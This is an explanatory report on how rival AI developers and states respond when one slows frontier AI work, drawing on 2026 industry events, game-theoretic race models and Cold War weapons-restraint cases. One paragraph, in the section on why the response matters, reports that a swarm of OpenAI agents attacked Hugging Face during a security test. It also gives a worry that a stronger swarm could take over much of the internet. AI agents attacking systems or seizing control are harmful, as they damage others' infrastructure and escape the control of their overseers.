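# How rival AI developers and states respond when one of them slows down

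## What is a unilateral AI slowdown, and what can rivals do in response?

A unilateral AI slowdown is a decision by one developer or state to train, use or release advanced AI later or more slowly than it could, without a binding promise from rivals to do the same. Proposals to slow AI go back to at least 2023, and companies began to act on them in 2026. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said on 30 November that it had put off training its next model, and its main competitor, OpenAI, had held back some of its work earlier in the year. When one developer or state slows down, its rivals can slow down too, carry on as before, or use the time to catch up. Much of the argument over slowing down alone is about which of these they would do.

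Under this definition, a developer slows down when it moves more slowly than it could have, so it can slow down while its models improve faster than ever. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in September 2026, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicted that progress "will still seem fast". He calls this "pacing" and says that it does not mean halting training. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who signed an open letter on pacing, wants a temporary slowdown to a rate well above today's, according to a remark quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

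### How developers build frontier models, and how others catch up

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Its developer builds it in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the developer gives the model tasks and rewards it for succeeding. Both stages use compute, the computing power from specialised chips, and a company that postpones one stage can use the same chips for the other.

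The lead, which is also the follower's lag, is the number of months between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. A fast follower matches a level the leader has already reached, soon afterward and at lower cost. Distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps it do this. Open weights, which are trained parameters that a developer has published, also help because anyone can download, run and modify the model.

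A single figure for the lead leaves out differences between capabilities. A follower may trail by weeks in one skill and by a year in another, and a slowdown can matter a great deal for the first and hardly at all for the second. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead refers to, how far ahead the leader is and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination.

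### The companies and the governments

The American companies at or near the frontier are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In September 2026, the newsletter writer Alberto thought that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated and that the others would struggle to catch them (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi and the start-ups Moonshot and Zhipu. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access and keep the weights private.

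The United States government uses export controls to restrict what Chinese developers can buy. These controls limit foreign sales of advanced chips, chip-making equipment or access to either. Kumari (2026), citing Reuters in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump opposes a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The United States and China have both official contacts and Track II dialogues, in which scientists, scholars and former officials talk without speaking for their governments.

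### Forms of slowdown

A developer can slow down by delaying a training run. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its security and safety work was not ready. Its existing models stayed on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Smaller-scale research also continued and will make up part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Customers therefore notice nothing at first, and competitors notice a difference only around the date when the postponed model would have come out.

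Restricting internal use is even less visible. AI companies use their newest models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, so keeping a finished model away from that work slows research directly. In November, Anthropic adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Amodei wants the industry to wait 60 to 90 days. Work on safety and security is exempt, and the company decides what counts.

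A company that delays or limits a model's release loses revenue immediately, and rivals can see what it has done. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter piece from techtrenches.dev). But a company may keep using a withheld model internally, in which case its research need not slow at all. Withholding a model also denies trailing developers the outputs they would need to distil it.

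Finally, a government can limit every developer in its territory. No domestic competitor then gains on another, though the limit is still unilateral with respect to other countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for an American law of this kind, with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve AI, and a general pacing of the frontier. Competition law gives companies a reason to prefer this route to a private deal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) explains that rivals who agree to pause may be jointly restricting output, which antitrust law can punish. A company commits no violation if it pauses purely on its own, since it has made no agreement, or if it pauses because the law requires it.

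A conditional commitment, a promise to hold back only if rivals do too, is not a unilateral slowdown. Anthropic made one in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, which said the company expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed it as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival would always refuse. The November delay had no such condition.

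### Matched, ignored, exploited

Rivals match a slowdown when they slow down too. Evidence of a match would be a rival postponing a scheduled training run or release, placing a new restriction on internal use, or moving researchers and chips from capabilities to safety. A statement of support does not qualify. Hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own call for limits on superintelligence, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, treated as an echo of his. According to techtrenches.dev, their post set no numeric threshold, timeline or enforcement body. The post may still lead to a match, but it did not itself postpone anything.

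Rivals can also match a slowdown only in part. In the game-theoretic model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each of two firms has a speed between zero (a pause) and one (a race at full speed). In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when one company adopts the pace that would be jointly best for all the companies, its rivals slow only part of the way. Anyone who reports that a rival "matched" a slowdown should therefore estimate how fully it did so.

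Rivals ignore a slowdown when they continue their releases, hiring and chip purchases as planned, but the gap still narrows. Suppose leader and follower normally advance at the same speed, and the leader drops to a fraction *s* of that speed for *T* months. Its lead then shrinks by (1 − *s*) × *T*. Half speed for six months shortens the lead by three months, and a complete stop for six weeks shortens it by about one and a half. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a six-week stop would erase half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. Six weeks is an upper estimate of Anthropic's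 delay, because the company did not stop all its research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that a slowdown shortens the time a follower will later need to catch up, even if the leader stays in front.

A rival exploits a slowdown when it speeds up, or takes customers, staff or position, because the other party slowed. It might bring a launch forward, offer discounts to the slower company's customers, recruit its researchers or buy the chip capacity it gave up. A follower that closes the gap at its old pace is ignoring the slowdown rather than exploiting it, however much it benefits.

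A rival may also slow down without choosing to. A follower that distils the leader's outputs, copies its methods and learns from its products what is achievable depends on the leader's progress. If the leader stops, the follower may continue until it nears the leader's last model and then slow down. Amodei concedes that, conversely, being ahead "accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that China would push the frontier very far if American companies paused. Roger Dearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, suspects that Chinese firms have begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder. Neither offers measurements. If they are right, the early months of a slowdown would mislead observers, because the gap would close as if the follower could overtake, and the follower would stall only later.

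### Why the response matters

A developer with a nine-month lead can spend three months on testing and security and still be first, but it can use those months only once. A company that has used up its lead and lost customers and researchers to a rival has less influence over what happens next, and its restraint matters less because it no longer has the most capable model. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that each company can slow its own pace but not the pace of others. A company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. It would also have to keep paying its bills. The same paper cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments that run for years.

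Anthropic wrote in June that a pause by one company would change which company leads but accomplish much less than a coordinated pause, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Such statements call for some care, because fear of rivals can be sincere but is also a convenient excuse for a company that would rather not slow down. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a race among actors who "individually wish, or claim to wish," to slow down but fear that others would overtake them.

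Continuing at speed also closes off options. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet, and no lead over a competitor would help a company undo that. The policy writer Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi, argues that human delays between models have so far given researchers a chance to probe each one and prepare defences, and that fully automated AI research would remove those delays. On this view, a company that races to keep its options open may be the first to build a system that nobody has had time to understand, and have few options left.

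Many in the industry see AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. He thinks the danger is already so great that capabilities research at a frontier company is irrational for whoever does it, and that one company stopping makes it easier for others to stop. He grants that his conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is. In August thezvi did not yet agree with him but was "a lot less confident" than two weeks earlier.

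Dearnaley illustrates the case against stopping alone by supposing that things have an 80% chance of going well if the careful company moves quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. If nobody follows the careful company's lead, stopping makes a good outcome less likely. Let *p* be the chance of a good outcome if the careful company continues, *q* the chance if it stops and the others race on, *m* the chance if all of them stop, and *r* the probability that rivals match. Stopping is the better choice when *r* is greater than (*p* − *q*) / (*m* − *q*). With Dearnaley's figures and a generous 95% for *m*, *r* would have to exceed about 57%. If the situation is more dangerous, so that *p* is 50% and *q* is 40%, the threshold falls to about 18% with the same *m*. The calculation leaves out partial matching and much else, but it helps explain why people who disagree about slowing down alone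 usually disagree about the danger, the rivals' response, or both.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Real slowdowns at the frontier have been few, recent and short, and their effects take time to appear. If a six-week delay to the start of a training run has any visible effect, it will be in a model released many months later, when chips, staff and methods will also have changed. Estimates of the gap between developers are too rough to show a six-week difference with any confidence.

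Classifying a response also requires knowing what the slower party and its rivals would otherwise have done, and nobody can observe either. Anthropic's delay shows how hard the first is to establish. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pre-training and would have turned to later stages anyway. A critic at techtrenches.dev objects that no outsider saw the original November date or can audit the new one. But in October Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, and the same critic accepts that the schedule really changed, since a false statement there carries legal risk. Amodei also says that the company is transferring more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security and similar work. That would be harder to fake than a change of date, and former employees could contradict a false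 claim.

Rivals' plans are even harder to reconstruct. OpenAI had its own safety incidents in 2026, so a pause there may not have been a response to another developer. A competitor that launches a model a week after the leader's announcement probably set the launch date long before. The best available evidence of what rivals had planned is commitments made before the slowdown, such as published release dates and chip orders, together with the reasons companies give at the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He was concerned with safety, but a schedule announced in advance would also let outsiders compare a developer's conduct with its plans. Without one, a rival's silence proves little because, as Anthropic notes, training runs are far easier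 to conceal than missile silos.

When the whole field is accelerating, a rival that "carries on as before" could be keeping its old pace or speeding up with everyone else. According to techtrenches.dev, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In such a period, a competitor that kept to its 2025 pace would be moving much more slowly than it could, while one that kept up with the trend would look to outsiders as though it were racing.

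## What do models of technology races predict a rival will do?

Nobody can observe what a rival would have done if the other side had kept going, so researchers also use models. They write down what each party stands to gain or lose and calculate which response would serve it best. Changing a single number can reverse the predicted response, as two small games show.

Two developers each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to slow down or race. The figures are the payoffs to one of them. The other has the same payoffs with the roles swapped.

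| First game | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival slows. Slowing earns 4*p* on average, and racing earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so slowing is better only if *p* is above two thirds. A developer that puts the chance at 60% should race, even though it would most prefer a joint slowdown, and a rival with the same doubts will race as well.

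| Second game | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 2 |

Only the payoff for racing alone has changed, from 3 to 5. Racing now earns 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from slowing, whatever the value of *p*. Even a developer that is certain its rival will slow does better by racing.

Game theorists call the first game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all keep to the hunt but lose it if one runs after a rabbit. The second is the prisoner's dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis compared the two in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a stag hunt, a promise or an inspection can change a developer's mind by raising *p*. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, only a change in the payoffs can do so, such as a law that penalises racing.

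Much of the dispute over AI is about which of these games the parties are playing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon name the second, the prisoner's dilemma, in the title of their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue for the first, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept the racers' premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that racing for it would risk great-power war and loss of control of the AI, so states that want to survive should prefer joint restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attribute the prisoner's dilemma view to their opponents and object that racing makes a rival more likely to race too.

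The person who draws up the table can also leave out an outcome. Jervis reprints a 1903 British army memorandum that favours building a railway to Seistan, near the Persian–Afghan border. It compares Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but omits the possibility that neither builds.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far developers would cut their precautions, which a two-choice game cannot show. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0,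 where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by *se*, where *e* is enmity, so the cut gains it ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at total safety if that is above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore lead to fewer precautions. A larger μ leads to more, because capability then matters more and cutting safety helps less.

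The probabilities of disaster below come from setting μ to 2 in their formulas.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to catch up, and a team that knows a rival is close behind does the same to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster. Extra teams usually add danger too. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters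 a great deal, a larger field can be safer, because a weak team that skimps on safety is less likely to beat all the others.

Armstrong and colleagues solve only for teams that choose at the same moment, but their payoffs also imply how a rival would respond if one team openly slowed first. Take two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1. If they choose at the same moment, both pick a safety level of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each expects a payoff of 0.25. If one team commits to total safety and the other believes it, the other's best reply is to raise its own level to about 0.82, a partial match like the one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The rival is now likely to win anyway, so it has less reason to take risks. The chance of disaster drops to about 12%, and the cautious team, which still wins a third of the time, expects 0.33. If the rival does not notice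 or believe the commitment, it stays at 0.5 and the cautious team expects only 0.125, half of what it would have expected without slowing.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The race happens once and has a finish line, safety always slows a team down, and only the winner's precautions matter. Every team understands the danger, and none considers a disaster worse than a bitter rival's victory. Racing looks much less attractive in some later models that drop the last assumption.

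### Telling restraint from preparation

Two parties that want only to be safe can still end up racing. Jervis attributes this to the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies.

The security dilemma is weaker when defence has the advantage over attack, and it nearly disappears when defensive measures look different from offensive ones. States satisfied with the status quo can then recognise one another, build only defences, and get a warning when another state starts building offensive weapons. Jervis's example is the submarine-launched missile of the 1970s. It was too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and useless for finding other submarines, so one side could add to its stock without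 the other needing to respond. Land-based missiles could hit either cities or the other side's missiles, so building more of them alarmed the other side whatever the purpose.

AI resembles the land-based missile more than the submarine, because a company that slows down can put the chips and models it holds back from one use to another. A rival that sees only the announcement cannot tell whether the other side is holding back or preparing to leap ahead. Restraint is more convincing, and safer to match, when it would not help a company prepare such a leap. Moving researchers from capabilities to security for a long time, for example, would be almost no help.

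Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does before it chooses. In the first game, for example, if the payoff for slowing alone is 1 instead of 0, slowing becomes worthwhile once *p* exceeds one half.

### Small steps and repeated play

Risking little at a time can limit the harm from being exploited. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, told a Harvard disarmament group in 1961 that "every move in the cold war induces a corresponding military reaction", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He found this hopeful because rivals that respond so quickly to threats might also respond to concessions.

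Charles Osgood called his method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a Portland magazine, reprints the rules from his 1962 book. The side that starts announces each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy and invites the other side to reciprocate in some form. It varies the kind of step and takes larger risks only as the other side reciprocates. It keeps going for a considerable time even without a reply, because a suspicious opponent will see the first step as a trick.

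The size of each step is hard to choose. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), describes steps small and reversible enough not to endanger the country that takes them, yet "large and indisputable enough" to convince the adversary that something has changed. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an article on the strategy, adds that a step must not be so extensive that the other side could not reciprocate. President Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 is the usual example. Anthropic's delay has several of the features Osgood wanted, since it is public, modest and reversible, and Amodei's call for an industry-wide waiting period on internal use comes close to an invitation to reciprocate.

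Small steps also turn one large decision into many, and repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, the second game is repeated, with a chance *d* after each round that another will follow, against a rival that slows until it sees racing and then races for good. Slowing earns 4 every round, while racing earns 5 once and 2 from then on, so slowing is the better policy if *d* is above one third. If the rival needs two rounds to notice the racing, *d* must exceed about 58%, and if it needs four, about 76%. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the link between repetition and cooperation famous around 1980 with computer tournaments of the repeated game. The most successful program, tit for tat, cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move.

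Repetition helps sustain cooperation only while the parties expect to meet again. A developer that believes the next model will permanently decide the race has no future rounds to consider, so it faces the same incentives as in a one-shot game.

### Models of AI races from 2026

In several recent models, a disaster can be worse than losing the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states choosing between pausing and racing to superintelligence. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both. *C* is the harm from that catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win. If the states are evenly matched, the prize is winner-takes-all and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for *C*. Below about 1.6, each state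 races whatever the other does. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each does best by copying the other, as in the first game. Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

If one state is ahead, the model has another possible outcome, called "Subversion", in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway, and the follower races to exploit the opening. Roussel and colleagues conclude from opinion polls, open letters and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023 that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. That evidence shows concern, but it falls well short of showing that any government gives the danger more weight than victory. President Trump's opposition to a slowdown suggests that the US government does not.

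*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models a race with no finishing line, in which two firms earn profits continuously. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, slower than a racing firm, and when the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all profits. If that risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain joint pacing, in which both slow to *g*. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, perpetual racing is no longer stable. In between, either can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

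In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower does not slow when the leader does. It runs at full speed until it draws level, and then, if the firms are in the pacing pattern, both hold to the speed of safety. In this report's terms, the rival first ignores the slowdown and later matches it. The attempt can also fail. In one example from the middle range, a leader with a small lead paces until its rival catches up, finds that the rival keeps racing, and then races too. It earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing at once, a loss of about 1.5%. The loss is small because the leader gained a period of safety in exchange for its lead. The example uses illustrative parameters, so it shows only that a failed slowdown need not be ruinous.

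*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a RAND paper, reaches a compatible conclusion using a different approach. It starts with games that model only the race, then adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment, which could create conditions for cooperation.

### Does the winner take everything?

Critics object that race models get their gloomy results by assuming that whoever finishes first wins nearly everything. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that AI would soon give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough for world domination. He points out that the United States failed to impose its will on far weaker opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and that its advantage over China is much smaller. If neither power can gain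 a decisive advantage, both could take the risks of racing and end up only in a stand-off like the nuclear one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that advocates of racing overestimate the gains. Both objections amount to lowering the 5 in the opening games to a 3.

The better models allow for races that aren't winner-take-all. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the loser receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, and lower enmity leads to more precautions. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, evenly matched states do best to match a pause once perceived danger passes a threshold, and cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers that threshold from about 1.6 to 0.8. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no prize for winning, but firms still race when the risk is low because each earns more by being more capable.

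People's beliefs about the prize may also matter more than its size. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. A government that wrongly expects the winner to take everything will behave like a player in the second game. The objection therefore refutes the claim that rivals are bound to race, but it doesn't show that they would match a slowdown.

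### What to look for in a rival

A rival is more likely to match a slowdown if it also believes the technology is dangerous. If the leader fears the technology and the follower does not, the result is Subversion. A rival's public statements are weak evidence of what it believes. Precautions that already put it at a disadvantage before anyone else slowed down, such as delayed releases or limits on internal use, are stronger evidence.

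The models' results seem to conflict on whether it helps for rivals to see each other's progress. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowledge of rivals' capabilities raises the risk. Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. The results differ because teams in the first model race once and can only react to being close, whereas firms in the second can respond to each other's conduct over time. A slowing developer therefore wants its restraint to be visible, and each side needs to learn quickly if the other speeds up. That depends on how long companies keep new models private and whether outside evaluators can see them in the meantime. At intermediate levels of risk, Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sustain pacing only if the delay before progress becomes visible is short enough, but when the risk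 is high they can sustain it however long the delay.

Slowing down in small steps requires less sacrifice and is easier for a rival to copy, but small steps are harder to detect, so the rival will have to learn of them through announcements, inspectors or the movement of staff and chips.

A large lead makes it safer to pause first, but it makes the rival less likely to match the pause quickly. The model by Roussel and colleagues can give one state a lead of 0.2, on a scale where racing is worth an extra 0.15. The leader will then pause whatever its rival does once *C* passes about 1.4, compared with 8.9 for evenly matched states. The follower, however, will match a pause only once *C* passes about 3.6, compared with 1.6 for evenly matched states. Jervis adds that a state made safe by superior strength alarms its neighbours, who know that it could exploit them. A follower will more readily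 believe in the leader's restraint if the leader also gives up some means of using its advantage, for example by letting outsiders check what its unreleased models are doing.

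## How did rival states respond to one-sided restraint in weapons programmes?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each halted parts of their weapons programmes without a binding promise from the other, and declassified records show much of what the other side did next. Four often-cited cases are the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet test halt of 1985 to 1987, and the American nuclear reductions of September 1991. Because these are well-known, hand-picked cases and not a representative sample, they can suggest what helps restraint spread but not how often it spreads.

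### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The nuclear powers tested bombs to find out whether new designs worked. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 tests in the atmosphere (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*), and public fear of fallout grew. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the others to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, while the Americans were about to begin one. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), Eisenhower complained that the Soviets had promised a halt in headlines and reserved the right to resume "in small type". The United States went ahead with its tests.

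Eisenhower changed course that summer. The Soviet announcement had put Washington under political pressure, and scientists from both sides met in Geneva to study whether a test ban could be policed. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. The next day, 22 August, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty talks unless the Soviet Union resumed. All three powers fitted in final tests before the talks opened on 31 October.

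The Soviet Union then tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower made the breach public in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) but continued the American halt for the time being, and the Soviet tests stopped. A year later he extended the halt by two months. *Time* reported that he overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which were uneasy because the halt was holding up research on compact weapons. At the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. From then on, the moratorium depended on little more than each side's expectation that the other would keep to it.

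The talks stalled over inspection. Distant instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviets regarded inspectors as spies. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of more than 40 tests in two months, including a 58-megaton explosion. In the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), American intelligence analysts estimated that Soviet leaders had decided to resume testing in late July, after many months of preparation at the test sites. The analysts thought they did so mainly because Soviet commanders wanted tests, above all for missile defence, and because Khrushchev wanted to frighten the West during the Berlin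 crisis. They also thought Moscow had expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame.

The Americans learned of the breach at once but took much longer to respond in kind. They tested underground in mid-September and did not test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviets. President Kennedy explained the delay in a televised address, the text of which is the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). He said the government had looked into keeping its tests permanently ready and found it impossible, because top scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never happen. The United States had learned enough, he said, "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

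Kennedy admitted that the Soviet tests had not given Moscow superiority. He was more worried about the next series, because Soviet laboratories could spend two or three years analysing the data from these tests. His figures imply that before the moratorium the Soviets had held 16 tests of about a megaton or more and the Americans 20. By the end of 1961 the Soviet total was 30.

The United States kept testing for seven months after the Soviet Union halted its tests, then matched the halt for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing. Together the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The treaty they signed with Britain in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which each side could detect without inspectors on the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal, and both superpowers switched to them.

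### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. He had ordered the first review of the subject in over 15 years, according to the *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) in the Public Papers of the Presidents. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States kept its chemical weapons, but Nixon promised that it would not be the first to use lethal ones.

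Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a Soviet promise. State Department historians say he meant this to prepare the way for an international convention against them and for American ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits their use in war. He also gave up little, because biological weapons depended on the weather and could infect the side that used them, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack.

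The Soviet Union seemed at first to match the US decision to give up biological weapons. In 1971 it dropped its demand that any treaty cover chemical weapons too, and in April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The convention has no inspection system. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to hide a much larger weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

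Western governments took about 16 years to get firm evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States accused the Soviets of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which many Western scientists found plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described the work. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

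It is less clear that the Soviets were exploiting American restraint. Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme better. The United States had turned laboratories at Fort Detrick, its main biological weapons centre, over to cancer research, but this evidently did not convince them. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that American double agents strengthened Soviet suspicions by passing Moscow false reports of a continuing programme. Soviet biologists had also told their leaders that genetic engineering would make new kinds of weapon possible, so the programme might well have grown even if the Americans had kept theirs.

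The Soviet Union never attacked the United States with biological weapons, and its secret programme did not upset the nuclear balance. The programme did the most harm to the people of Sverdlovsk and to confidence in the Biological Weapons Convention.

### The Soviet test halt of 1985 to 1987

In July 1985 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing from 6 August until at least the end of the year. He invited the United States to join, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Await U.S. Reply on A-Tests* (1985). The Reagan administration declined and conducted 15 underground tests in the first year of the moratorium, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*. The total had reached 24 by December 1986, according to a Soviet count reported by the Los Angeles Times (1986).

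Gorbachev extended the Soviet halt in nuclear testing four times. In March 1986 he promised that it would last until the next American test, which came on 10 April. The Soviet news agency announced the end of the halt the next day, but after the Chernobyl accident Gorbachev extended it until August, and then until January 1987. The Soviets tested again in February 1987, after the first American test of that year. The halt had lasted almost 19 months, and few leaders have more closely followed Osgood's advice to persist with small steps even if the other side does not reciprocate.

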